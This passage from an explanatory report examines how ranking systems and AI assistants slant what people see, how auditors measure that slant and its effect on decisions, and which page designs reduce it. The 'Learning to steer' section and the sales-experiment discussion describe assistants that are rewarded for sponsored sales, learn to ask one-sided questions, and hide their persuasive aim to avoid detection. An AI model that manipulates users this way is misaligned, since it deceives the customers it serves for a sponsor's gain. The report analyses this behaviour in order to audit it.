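| Searches so far | Clicks on surgery page | Clicks on exercise page | Surgery's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 370 | 300 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 3,610 | 3,000 | 610 |
| 100,000 | 36,010 | 30,000 | 6,010 |

The less appealing page's lead in clicks keeps growing, which makes its position seem justified. If the exercise page had started on top, it would have received 450 clicks per 1,000 searches and the surgery page 240, and that order would have lasted too. A page in second place can catch up only if it is more than 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as appealing as the page above it, and the exercise page is only 1.25 times as appealing.

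Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic (2019), in *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes*, prove a general version of this result. If people look more often at higher positions and the system ranks items by popularity, the order eventually stops changing. More than one final order is usually possible, and some put worse items above better ones. A chance run of early clicks can decide which order becomes permanent. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018) finds that if attention is concentrated enough on the top results, both the leading site's total visits and its share of visits grow over time.

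A search engine can correct for position by dividing each page's clicks by the share of people who looked at it. In the example, that gives 360 ÷ 0.9 = 400 for surgery and 300 ÷ 0.6 = 500 for exercises, which restores the right order. But the correction requires an accurate estimate of how many people look at each position, which the marketplace company had misjudged until it randomised part of its ranking.

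The correction also fails for pages that nobody sees. Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, point out that a system that shows only the items it predicts are relevant can find out that some of them are irrelevant, but has no way to find out that a hidden item is relevant. Google would get little evidence that shoppers liked a price-comparison site on the fourth page of its results, because few shoppers would see it.

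The scores professionals use can have the same blind spot. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, give the example of lenders, who learn whether people repay only if they lend to them. If software wrongly marks a group as risky and the lender rejects everyone in it, the lender will get no repayment data that could correct the mistake. A decision can also help a prediction come true. A borrower rated high-risk may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Pagan and colleagues add that feedback can also reduce bias, depending on the loop.

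### Learning to steer

In the example with the two pages, the search engine misreads clicks that its own ranking caused. A system trained to increase clicks, sales or approval can go further and learn which ways of presenting information produce them. During training, it tries different behaviours, receives a score for each result, and repeats the high-scoring behaviours more often, so it can learn a behaviour that nobody described or even imagined.

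Li's figures illustrate how this might happen, although Li did not train a model this way. Suppose an assistant asks a neutral question 90% of the time and, by chance, a one-sided question 10% of the time. The sponsored product sells in 40% of conversations after the neutral question and in 70% after the one-sided one. If each round of training makes a question more common in proportion to its sales rate, the odds of the one-sided question rise by a factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.4 = 1.75 every round. The assistant then asks it 65% of the time after five rounds and 97% after ten. Real training is noisier, but it also tends to make the one-sided question more common as long as that question leads to more sales.

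In Li's simulation, mentioning the platform's commercial interest had no effect on the assistant. That result does little to rule out a slant from this kind of training, which doesn't depend on telling the assistant about any interest. The score only has to be higher when the outcome favors the sponsor.

What the system learns depends on what the company rewards. In Salvi's experiment, persuasion greatly increased the share of people who chose sponsored books, but it did not clearly increase the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar. Rewarding a system for selling sponsored books would therefore have strongly favored persuasion, while rewarding it for selling any book would have favored persuasion only a little. Customer ratings would not reliably expose the problem, since most people who talked to the persuasive assistants noticed no bias.

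A system can also learn to steer people when its only task is prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues explain that a predictive system can perform better by finding patterns in people's behavior or by influencing that behavior. Pagan and colleagues describe how a news recommender can do the latter. It promotes articles about a political issue, and the articles shift the reader's opinion. The reader's later choices then fit the recommendations better, and the company may see only that its predictions have improved.

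The experiments from 2026 support parts of this account. Salvi and colleagues show that current models can find effective sales tactics by themselves once they have a goal, and Li shows that a one-sided question can increase sponsored choices. But in both studies the models were told to favour the sponsor, and neither study trained a model on the resulting sales. The results give good reason to expect that training for sponsored sales would reward steering, but they are not evidence that any shopping assistant now in use has learned to steer.

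### What intention changes

Intention matters mainly for deciding blame. Google chose to exempt its own service from the criteria that demoted its rivals. In the example with the two knee pages, nobody chose to put the worse page first, but the engineers did choose to rank pages by clicks. They would be harder to excuse if they knew about the problem and left it alone.

The remedy also depends on the source of the slant. A regulator can order a company to stop a deliberate practice, and the Commission also barred Google from achieving the same result through any other measure with an equivalent "object or effect". Such an order would do little about a click loop, which engineers have to fix by changing what the system learns from. Treating websites equally would not help a patient who searches only for "knee surgery benefits" either.

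Deliberate steering can be easier to prove because people leave records of their plans. The Commission had Google's internal documents as well as data on about 1.7 billion searches. But someone who intends to steer may try to hide it. When Salvi and colleagues told the assistant to conceal its aim, it persuaded fewer people, but the average detection score fell by almost half.

A conversation may not reveal whether the recommendation was good for the customer. In Li's headphone example, a shopper who cares most about comfort would give the same answer as one who cares most about the feature the assistant left out. The two transcripts would be identical, and both shoppers would get B, which is right for only one of them. Li had an AI judge assess 20 conversations with one-sided questions. The judge found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, including five that were clearly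 worse for the shopper than the best option. But when it assessed the questions separately, it marked all 20 as failing to cover the important trade-off.

A hidden intention makes no difference by itself to the person deciding. If the patient never reaches the page about exercises, she misses the same information whether a company demoted it, a clinic outranked it or earlier clicks pushed it down the list. She can react to the intention only if she learns of it. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored and let people reconsider, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive assistant. That is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, and the rest stayed with the book the assistant had helped them choose.

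## How to audit what a system shows and what it changes

A content audit measures what a system shows, and an influence audit measures how much that changes what people decide. Neither can replace the other. For example, suppose two search engines answer questions about knee injuries. Researchers randomly assign each engine's users to see either its ordinary page or a balanced page with five links for each treatment.

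| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Links favouring surgery on the ordinary page | 8 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Users who choose surgery after the ordinary page | 70 in 100 | 60 in 100 |
| Users who choose surgery after the balanced page | 70 in 100 | 50 in 100 |

A content audit alone would flag engine A, because its page is more slanted. But A's users have mostly made up their minds, so the slant doesn't change their decisions. An influence audit alone would find no problem with A, although its slant could start to matter as soon as undecided patients used it. The influence audit would also show that B moves about 10 in every 100 patients towards surgery, but not what on the page causes this.

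Published audits usually measure either what a system shows or what it changes, not both. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* is a content audit that measured what the summaries said and cited, but not what people did with them. Agarwal and Sen ran an influence audit, a field experiment that measured clicks but not whether the summaries were one-sided.

### Scripted accounts and donated data

A content auditor needs a sample of what the system shows, and can get one by writing software that behaves like a user, typing queries and saving the results. Damião, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Gatekeeping*, used such bots to find out why people see different results for the same search. Their first bots differed only in location (Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York). The next set also differed in browser language, and the last set had browsing histories too, which the researchers created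 by sending each bot to 20 news pages. The bots typed identical queries at the same time into Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Some queries concerned the Israel-Palestine conflict, and others were everyday searches such as "how to tie a tie".

Damião and colleagues added one feature at a time so they could see what each contributed. Results differed more between bots for queries about the conflict than for ordinary ones. Browsing history changed the results on Google and DuckDuckGo, which say they limit this kind of tailoring. Yahoo says it uses browsing history, but its results changed the least.

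Scripted accounts give the auditor control, but the auditor has to choose what the accounts search for. Ekström, Madison and colleagues (2023), in *The Search Query Filter Bubble*, found that people tended to pick the query that matched their own leaning on every topic tested except Islam. Across 48 search terms, the query's leaning explained 36.3% of the variation in the leaning of Google's top results. If every account types the same neutral phrase, the audit will miss differences in results that come from people's choice of query.

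The alternative is to ask real users to donate their data. Rutgers' *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* describes a study in which 1,021 volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results around the 2018 and 2020 American elections. As mentioned earlier, they chose more partisan news than Google showed them. According to Scientific American's *People, Not Google's Algorithm, Create Their Own Partisan 'Bubbles' Online*, Google's results differed little by party, but people aged 65 and over saw slightly more right-leaning links whatever their politics.

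Donated data show what people see but not why, and the volunteers who donate them may be unlike the public. If older users get different results, Google may be treating them differently, or they may be typing different queries. An auditor can help separate these explanations by collecting queries from older and younger volunteers and having identical bots repeat them. If the bots get similar results for both sets of queries, the original difference probably comes from something about the users' accounts. If the bots' results differ, it comes at least partly from the queries.

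### Separating the sources from the ranking

If a page of results is slanted, the ranking may be responsible, or the available material may have been slanted already. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, developed a way to separate the two. Each item gets a score, s, from −1 (entirely for one side) to +1 (entirely for the other). The auditor then calculates:

- Source slant = the average score of all the items relevant to the query.
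- Running mean at position r, B(r) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sᵣ) ÷ r, the average score of the top r results.
- Output slant = the average of B(1), B(2) and so on, down to the last result.
- Ranking slant = output slant − source slant.

Averaging the running means gives more weight to higher-ranked results, because the first result counts in every running mean and the last counts in only one.

Suppose only six pages exist about the patient's knee injury. Three favour surgery (+1) and three favour exercises (−1), so the source slant is 0. The table compares a ranking that puts all the surgery pages first with one that alternates between surgery and exercise pages.

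| Position | Surgery first: score | Running mean | Alternating: score | Running mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 3 | +1 | 1.00 | +1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.50 | −1 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −1 | 0.20 | +1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −1 | 0.00 | −1 | 0.00 |
| **Output slant** | | **0.62** | | **0.26** |

All of this slant comes from the ranking. Even the alternating list leans towards surgery, because one side has to go first. A search engine could choose at random which side to start with, which would remove this slant on average but not from any single page.

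The measure also depends on how much attention it assumes each result gets. With six results, the first carries 41% of the total weight, so a list with one surgery page, then three exercise pages, then the other two surgery pages scores almost 0. That score is reasonable if the first result gets about 41% of people's attention, and in the Powermeter experiment it got 43% of clicks. But with 20 results, the formula gives the first only 18%. An auditor who has data on how far down people look can use it to set the weights instead.

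Kulshrestha and colleagues applied the method to Twitter in December 2015, during a week with one Democratic and one Republican presidential debate. They saved the top 20 results for 25 queries every ten minutes and collected the 8.2 million tweets from which Twitter had chosen them. Scores ran from −1 for Republican to +1 for Democratic.

The ranking sometimes reversed the slant of the sources. Tweets mentioning the Republican candidate Chris Christie leaned Democratic (+0.27), but the results page leaned Republican (−0.14), so the ranking added −0.41. An auditor who saw only the results page would have reported a mild slant and missed the ranking's much larger effect. For the Democrat Bernie Sanders, most of the slant on the results page (0.71) was already in the tweets (0.55).

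This could have happened without anyone at Twitter intending it. When the researchers ranked the tweets about Christie only by how often people had shared them, the ranking slant was −0.40, almost the same as Twitter's own. The scores also have an important weakness. They describe the likely politics of a tweet's author and not what the tweet says, so a Democrat's joke at Christie's expense would count the same as a Democrat's praise for him.

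A ranking can also reduce slant. Olsson, Madison and Ekström (2025), in *Is Google Liberal on Immigration?*, collected Google's top 30 links for eight immigration-related terms from eight Swedish municipalities. Five raters judged the pages favourable to immigration overall, but the favourable links tended to rank lower. Petrova (2026), in *Does Google Search favor a liberal view on immigration?*, explains that the top places usually went to neutral pages, such as government sites and encyclopedias, so the ranked page was less slanted than the same links in no order. The raters were all students, and the searches date from November 2020. The researchers also could not see Google's full pool of pages, so they could measure the effect of ordering the top 30 but not of choosing them.

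### Checking AI summaries

An AI summary has no ranked items to score, so auditors usually check its claims against the pages it cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each from a browser with no history. Google produced a summary for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for other queries.

The researchers then used an AI model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages.

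| Result of the check | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, clearly or in vaguer terms | 89.0% |
| Omitted: no cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |
| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous: the cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

11.0% of claims were unsupported, mostly through omission. Human checkers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. In the other two, the model had rated the claims as better supported than they were.

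The true share of unsupported claims may still be lower than 11.0%, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media or video sites such as YouTube. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%. An unsupported claim can also be true, since Google may have gotten it elsewhere.

The rule used to check claims can change an audit's result considerably. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined 3,474 of Google's summaries on medical questions. Only about half of the 24,060 statements in them had a checkable citation. The researchers' software classified 47.1% of these as supported, or an estimated 56.7% after they corrected for the software being stricter than human coders. In the larger audit, 94.8% of health claims were supported.

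Part of the gap probably comes from how the audits defined support. The medical audit checked each statement against its own citation, whereas the larger audit accepted support from any page the summary cited. A correct claim linked to the wrong page would fail the first test but pass the second if another cited page supported it. The first test better matches what a patient does when clicking the link beside a sentence to check it. The audits also used different queries, and the larger one included only 74 health summaries.

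Neither test measures slant. If the patient's summary covered only the four trials that favoured surgery, and cited each one correctly, every claim would pass. An auditor would have to compare the summary with all ten trials to detect the slant.

### Political and conspiracy-related searches

For *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent bots to four search engines and two chatbots before the 2024 European and American elections. The bots searched from five European countries and 15 American counties, using neutral queries such as "Who should I vote for". The researchers saved about 4,360 results pages and 205 chatbot answers. For the search engines, they counted the parties, politicians and issues named in headlines and web addresses.

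In Europe, all four search engines and ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than any other political family. In the United States, search engines mentioned the two main parties about equally. But when the bots asked about important issues, 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters. Excluding the economy, which voters of both parties care about, the figure was 62%.

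These results seem to conflict with earlier audits, which found some evidence of a modest left-wing leaning in Google's results, according to *Novelty in News Search*. Both could be right, because many earlier auditors scored the politics of the websites that appeared, while Damião and colleagues counted who was mentioned. A left-leaning newspaper's warning about a far-right party would count as left-wing by the first method and as a far-right mention by the second. Counting mentions measures how visible a party is but doesn't show whether the coverage helps it.

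*Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Ramsay, 2026) describes an audit by Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam. During a week in January, they searched Google for "chemtrails", the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, and for "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to control residents. They used both ordinary search terms and ones that a believer might type, such as "15 minute city segregation".

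When queries used believers' terms, the summaries usually rejected the conspiracy theory, but often did little more than call it misinformation. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. The wording of the query notably affected the summaries, particularly for less familiar stories. Google replied that the summaries "aim to match content from the web to the words in your query", and that the vast majority are accurate.

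An audit should also record when no summary appears. ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) reports that nearly half of more than 17,000 political and news searches in Australia produced a summary. Google most often withheld summaries for searches about political figures and sensitive political topics, and didn't explain why. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, only 7.5% of political queries produced a summary. Neither figure is a general rate for political searches. The two audits covered different countries and years, and the choice of queries probably matters too, since trending searches are often just a name and summaries mostly appear for questions.

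### Choosing a baseline

Before measuring slant, an auditor has to choose a baseline. Pitoura, Tsaparas and colleagues (2017), in *On Measuring Bias in Online Information*, suggest several, including the data the system drew on, expert judgement, opinion polls and the combined results of several providers. They also propose measuring slant as the largest gap between any viewpoint's share of the results and its share of the baseline.

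To compare the candidates, suppose the patient's page has six links favouring surgery and four favouring exercises. As in earlier examples, 80 of the 100 good pages on the web favour surgery, but only four of the ten trials do. On a rival search engine, seven links in ten favour surgery.

| Baseline | Share favouring surgery | Slant of the patient's page |
|---|---|---|
| Source pool | 80% | 20 points towards exercises |
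| Rival system | 70% | 10 points towards exercises |
| Equal time | 50% | 10 points towards surgery |
| Expert judgement based on the trials | 40% | 20 points towards surgery |

Each row is correct, but each measures something different. Comparing the page with the source pool shows what the search engine added, so the pool is the fairest baseline for judging the engine's ranking. It is a poor guide to whether the page will mislead the patient, because the pool may be slanted. Pitoura and colleagues note that a company can also introduce bias when it collects the data, and that outsiders often cannot see the pool.

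For the patient, expert judgement is the most useful baseline, since she wants to know which treatment works. It is much less useful in an election, where no expert can say how much attention each party deserves. Equal time is a natural choice between two candidates, but it is unclear whether a new party with a few hundred members should get as much space as the government. Equal time also fails when one side is wrong. Kasianenko and colleagues faulted summaries that treated a conspiracy theory as half of a debate, even though such summaries are balanced by the standard of equal time.

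A rival system is easy to observe and useful for spotting an outlier, but it can't reveal a slant that every system shares.

The result of an audit can depend on which part of the page the auditor uses as a baseline. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. The sources in Google's summaries scored 0.110 higher on average than all the links on the same results page, but 0.037 lower than the top link. Google and its critics could therefore each truthfully cite a comparison that supports their view of the summaries. The comparison with the top link is probably closer to what a summary replaces, because most people read only the top few links.

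If no baseline is neutral, auditors can test whether their conclusion holds under different ones. Damião and colleagues compared political mentions in Europe with four baselines: an equal share for each political family, past election results, polls and media coverage. They found more mentions of the far right than expected under any of these, although Google's results in Germany and Austria did not follow this pattern. Agreement between baselines makes the finding much harder to dismiss as a product of the researchers' choice, though it doesn't make any of them neutral.

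### Measuring the change in decisions

An influence audit randomly assigns people to different versions of a display and compares their decisions, as in the experiments described earlier. The auditor can also assign cases rather than people, and can withhold the display from one group rather than change it.

An experiment of this kind measures one change to the display. To describe how much a company could do, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined performative power as the largest average change in people's behaviour that a platform could cause by changing its algorithm within a given set of options:

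P = the largest value, over all options f in F, of (1 ÷ |U|) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, and |U| is their number. F is the set of changes that the company could make. For each person u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do after change f. The function "dist" measures how far apart the two are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for everyone.

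Nobody can test every option, but testing one gives a lower bound on P. If a change to the ranking would alter the choices of 10 people in 100, then P is at least 0.10, because the company could make that change or a more effective one. Hardt and colleagues prove that P is at least as large as the effect of swapping the top two items, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does. They apply this to earlier research on search advertising, where moving an advertisement from second place to first gained it 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the click rate in second place. The Powermeter experiment used the same reasoning to set a lower bound for Google.

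The difference between two groups is also a lower bound because switches in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a new page leads 15 patients in 100 to switch to surgery and five to switch away from it. The experiment will show a net change of 10, but the page has changed 20 decisions. The formula counts all 20 because it adds distances regardless of direction.

A company can have high performative power without having used it or harmed anyone. A search engine with excellent results might have high performative power because people have good reason to trust it. Hardt and colleagues suggest using the measure to identify markets that deserve closer investigation.

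### Testing risk scores in court

For *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of giving judges algorithmic risk scores in real criminal cases. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge had to decide soon after each arrest whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, an algorithmic tool, used age and criminal history to score the risk that the person would miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and its scores led to a recommendation.

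Court staff calculated scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order as cases arrived, so prosecutors couldn't choose which scores the judge saw. In the first analysis, which covered 1,891 cases, the judge released 74.8% of people without cash bail when the scores were withheld (705 of 943) and 74.4% when they were provided (705 of 948).

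Staff had calculated a recommendation in every case, so before concluding that the judge ignored the scores, researchers could also check how often her decisions matched it, including when she hadn't seen it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) did this with slightly updated data in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
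| Judge required cash bail, tool recommended release | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge released, tool recommended cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |

The scores moved the judge's decisions towards the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points. Some of these changes made her more lenient and others made her stricter, so they almost cancelled out in the overall release rate. An auditor who looked only at that rate would have missed them.

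It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved. A judge makes a mistake if she releases someone who then misses court, or requires bail from someone who would have turned up anyway. Researchers can observe only the first kind of mistake, just as lenders never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. This is called the selective labels problem.

Randomisation avoids this problem when comparing two groups. The number of unnecessary bail decisions equals the number of people who would have turned up if released, minus the number who were released and did turn up. Nobody knows the first number, but random assignment makes it about the same proportion of both groups, so it roughly cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. From the counts in the first analysis, the error rate for missed court dates was about 0.8 percentage points higher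 with the scores, a difference well within what chance could produce. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, and found that following the tool's recommendation in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, both for missed court dates and for violent crime.

In a later trial in Utah, the tool had a clearer effect on release. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 cases in which judges decided from written files, without a hearing. The share of all cases in which the tool recommended release but the judge required cash bail was 52.7% when judges could not see the recommendation and 46.1% when they could. Judges released people without bail in about 18% of cases when they did not have the tool and 24% when they did. The Utah judges were generally harsher than the tool, so following its recommendations more often meant releasing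 more people. The same tool can therefore change release rates in one court and leave them almost unchanged in another, depending on how harsh the judges already were.

Both trials may understate the tool's influence, because a judge who sees scores in half her cases can learn what the tool scores as risky and apply that to the other half. Still, the results fit the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

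### What gets in the way

A personalised system may have no single display to audit. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, tested how much an AI agent's stored notes about a user affect the sources it cites. Six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections in 3,000 trials, with the same search results each time a question was asked. When the notes said that the user preferred a certain publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points. An auditor using a scripted account with no history would have found neither effect.

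The same model can also answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. Auditors therefore need to run each query several times, or from pairs of identical accounts, to measure how much results vary by chance before they attribute a difference to the user.

Hagar got this control by running the models in open-source software that showed every instruction and stored note. Commercial assistants seldom let users see these. The experiment shows how models respond to such notes, but not which notes a company's product keeps or how it uses them.

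The pages a system cites can also change before anyone checks them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, only 48.2% of claims in the climate category appeared to be supported, mainly because many of the searches were for weather forecasts. The temperatures had changed by the time the researchers' software visited the cited pages, sometimes days later, so Google may have reported the earlier ones correctly.

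Companies control access to their systems and can make auditing difficult without forbidding it. The same researchers had to imitate human typing, retry searches when Google asked for proof that a person was present, and adapt to frequent changes to Google's page code. They ask for a data service designed for auditors. Kulshrestha's group could separate the sources from the ranking only because Twitter let outsiders collect the tweets at the time. Researchers can audit influence without the company's help by using a browser extension like Powermeter, with the limits already described.

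Finally, an effect can be real but too small for the sample. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share of people who would make the choice anyway and d is the change that the auditor wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true change of that size at the usual level of statistical significance. If half of patients would choose surgery, detecting a change of 10 percentage points takes about 400 people per group. Detecting a change of 2 points takes about 10,000.

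The Wisconsin trial had about 945 cases per group, so researchers could reliably detect only a change of roughly 6 percentage points or more in the release rate. The trial found almost no difference, but the true effect could still be 3 or 4 points in either direction. In a county that handles thousands of arrests, an effect of that size could change whether dozens of people a year have to find money for bail.

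### An audit in steps

An auditor who wanted to know whether a search engine steers patients with knee injuries could proceed as follows:

1. Define the decision and the people who make it, such as the choice between surgery and exercises by patients who have not yet seen a surgeon.
2. Choose at least two baselines before collecting any data, and write down what each would show. Here, the trials would show whether the page misleads patients, and the pool of available pages would show whether the ranking is responsible.
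3. Ask real patients for the queries they typed. Run each query from scripted accounts that differ in one feature at a time, and include pairs of identical accounts to measure chance variation.
4. Save the whole results page and every page it cites at the moment of the search, and repeat the searches over several weeks.
5. Have at least two people score each item without knowing its position or which system displayed it. If software does the scoring, have people check a random sample, and publish the rule for what counts as support.
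6. Calculate the slant against each baseline, giving more weight to the items that people are more likely to see. If the direction of the slant depends on the baseline, report that as the finding.
7. Decide on the smallest change in decisions that would matter, and calculate the sample from it. For a change of 5 percentage points, the rule of thumb gives about 1,600 patients per group.
8. Randomly assign new patients to the ordinary page, a page that matches one of the baselines, or no page. Record which treatment they choose as well as what they click, and give everyone the full evidence before they act on their choice.
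9. Compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who clicked nothing. Report the margin of error even if there is no clear difference, and check whether people moved in opposite directions.
10. If the page does change decisions, alter one part of it at a time, such as the order or the summary, and repeat the experiment to find out which part is responsible.

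## Designs that reduce steering

Researchers have tried to reduce steering by changing the page itself, the wording of advice, when people see the advice, and the goal that engineers set for the system. Several of these changes work, but all have drawbacks, and some could be used just as effectively to steer people.

### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein and colleagues tested remedies for slanted search rankings in the days before the British election of May 2015. They recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries, although 86% were American and 11% Indian. Participants used the group's mock search engine and were then asked to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Two thirds saw the 15 pages most favourable to one candidate ranked above the 15 most favourable to the other. For the remaining third, pages favouring each candidate alternated.

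The researchers also randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first saw no warning. The second saw a banner above the results with a caution symbol and the name of the candidate the ranking favoured. The third saw the banner and a label beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured. Each row of the table covers the 800 people in one group who saw a slanted ranking.

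| Warning | Switched to favoured candidate | Switched away | Manipulation power | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 182 | 29 | 39.0% | 19.1 |
| Banner | 120 | 32 | 22.1% | 11.0 |
| Banner and labels | 102 | 50 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

The banner worked almost entirely by stopping people from switching to the favoured candidate. Adding labels stopped another 18 people, but 18 more also switched away from that candidate. Epstein and colleagues suspect reactance, the tendency to resist attempts at persuasion. The labels also made the other side easier to find, because people could see that the slant reversed at the sixteenth result. They opened more pages and spent more time from that point on. The experiment doesn't show whether voters switched away because they learned something from those pages or because the warning irritated them.

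Only alternating the results eliminated the effect. Among the 400 people who saw alternating results and no warning, 52 switched to Miliband and 39 to Cameron, so the changes largely cancelled out. However, the alternating page was also the baseline for the other groups, so comparing it with that baseline could not show an effect. Its ranking still slanted slightly towards Cameron, by 0.39 on a scale from −5 to +5, compared with about 2.8 for each of the slanted rankings.

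Epstein and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on the influence of rankings, because they used the most one-sided pages they had and recruited people who were unlikely to hold strong opinions. They also tested only one search per person, so they could not tell whether a warning makes people any harder to sway in later searches without one.

### Why noticing the slant was not enough

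As in the earlier election experiments, people who noticed the slant without help did not resist it.

| Warning | People who reported a bias | Manipulation power among them | Manipulation power among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 67.9% | 36.8% |
| Banner | 21.5% | 16.7% | 23.6% |
| Banner and labels | 23.4% | 15.9% | 13.3% |

Few people reported a bias even when a banner announced it, because the researchers used the same narrow measure of awareness as in the earlier experiments.

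Epstein's group thinks that people who trust search engines take a visible slant as a sign that the favoured candidate is better. When a banner shows them that the slant comes from the ranking, they no longer have reason to treat a long run of favourable pages as evidence for the candidate.

The explanation is plausible, but these figures only partly support it. Noticing the slant was not randomly assigned, and the gap between 16.7% and 23.6% could be due to chance. With labels, people who reported a bias were no less affected than the rest. There is stronger evidence that the banner helped people who never mentioned a bias, since manipulation power among them fell from 36.8% to 23.6%.

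Vague warnings seem to be much less effective. Epstein and colleagues note that in Ludolph's vaccination experiment, a general warning about misleading pages had little or no effect without clear facts. Labels on sponsored books also made little difference when a persuasive shopping assistant recommended them. One reason may be that a label on a results page helps the reader find opposing views, while a label in a conversation leaves the sales pitch unchanged and adds no information about competing books.

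Someone also has to detect the slant before a warning can appear, and a company that slants its results on purpose has no reason to disclose it. Epstein and colleagues propose a browser extension that would score each page's language and insert warnings independently of the company. Scoring whole news outlets would be easier but less precise. Either method would make mistakes, and the experiment did not test a banner that named the wrong candidate.

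### Hiding results that people already agree with

Warnings can also target the reader's own habits, such as confirmation bias, which leads people with strong opinions to tend to open pages that agree with them. Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*, tried to counter this with 328 people who held strong views on one of four topics, such as whether school uniforms should be compulsory. Each person saw twelve search results in random order, six on each side. For some people, the researchers hid the four results that agreed with them most clearly behind labels that warned of confirmation bias and advised choosing another result. People could still press a button to reveal each hidden result.

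Pages that agreed with the reader received 58% of clicks when nothing was hidden and 34% when the researchers hid four of them under a warning. For a third group, the researchers hid four results at random under the same warning. In both groups with hidden results, those results made up a third of the list but received about 10% of the clicks. People may have trusted the label even when it was wrong, or they may have skipped anything that took an extra click. When four agreeing results were hidden, only two of the eight visible ones agreed with the reader, so someone choosing among those eight at random would have opened agreeing pages 25% of the time.

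Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024) ran a second experiment with 307 people to separate the effect of labeling search results from the effect of hiding them (*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*). Search results that agreed with a person's view received 53% of clicks when shown normally, 41% when only labeled, and 34% when both labeled and hidden. More than half of the people with hidden results never pressed the button to reveal one.

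Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while a label alone lets them choose. They point out that labels without hiding reduced clicks when placed on results that agreed with a person's view, but not when placed on random results, which suggests that people may have checked whether the warning made sense. But this difference missed the strict statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance, so it is not strong evidence for labels.

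Neither labels nor hiding had a detectable effect on how much people's attitudes changed. People who opened no pages changed their attitudes about as much as those who did, so the titles and extracts on the results page may have been enough to change them. A design that changes what people click may therefore have no effect on their opinions. Such a design also needs to know what each user thinks, and Rieger and colleagues warn that storing people's political views would conflict with European data protection rules. They suggest using only what a person does within a single search session.

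### Instructions and flags

Advice can tell someone what to do or describe what the machine has detected and leave the decision to them. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested whether this difference matters when the advice is biased. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or, if they thought he might become violent, the police. The researchers randomly varied whether the man was black or white and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

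Some participants received no advice. The rest received it from a language model that was either fair or biased towards sending the police to black and Muslim men. (Biasing it took only 2,000 short example sentences.) Half of the groups that received advice were given an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". For the other half, the model flagged the call for risk of violence or showed no flag.

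Without advice, neither clinicians nor non-experts treated the men significantly differently by race or religion. With biased instructions, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for a black man as for a white one. At that ratio, a clinician who called the police for 30% of white men would do so for about 40% of black men. The biased instructions affected non-experts about as much. With biased flags, neither group showed a significant difference.

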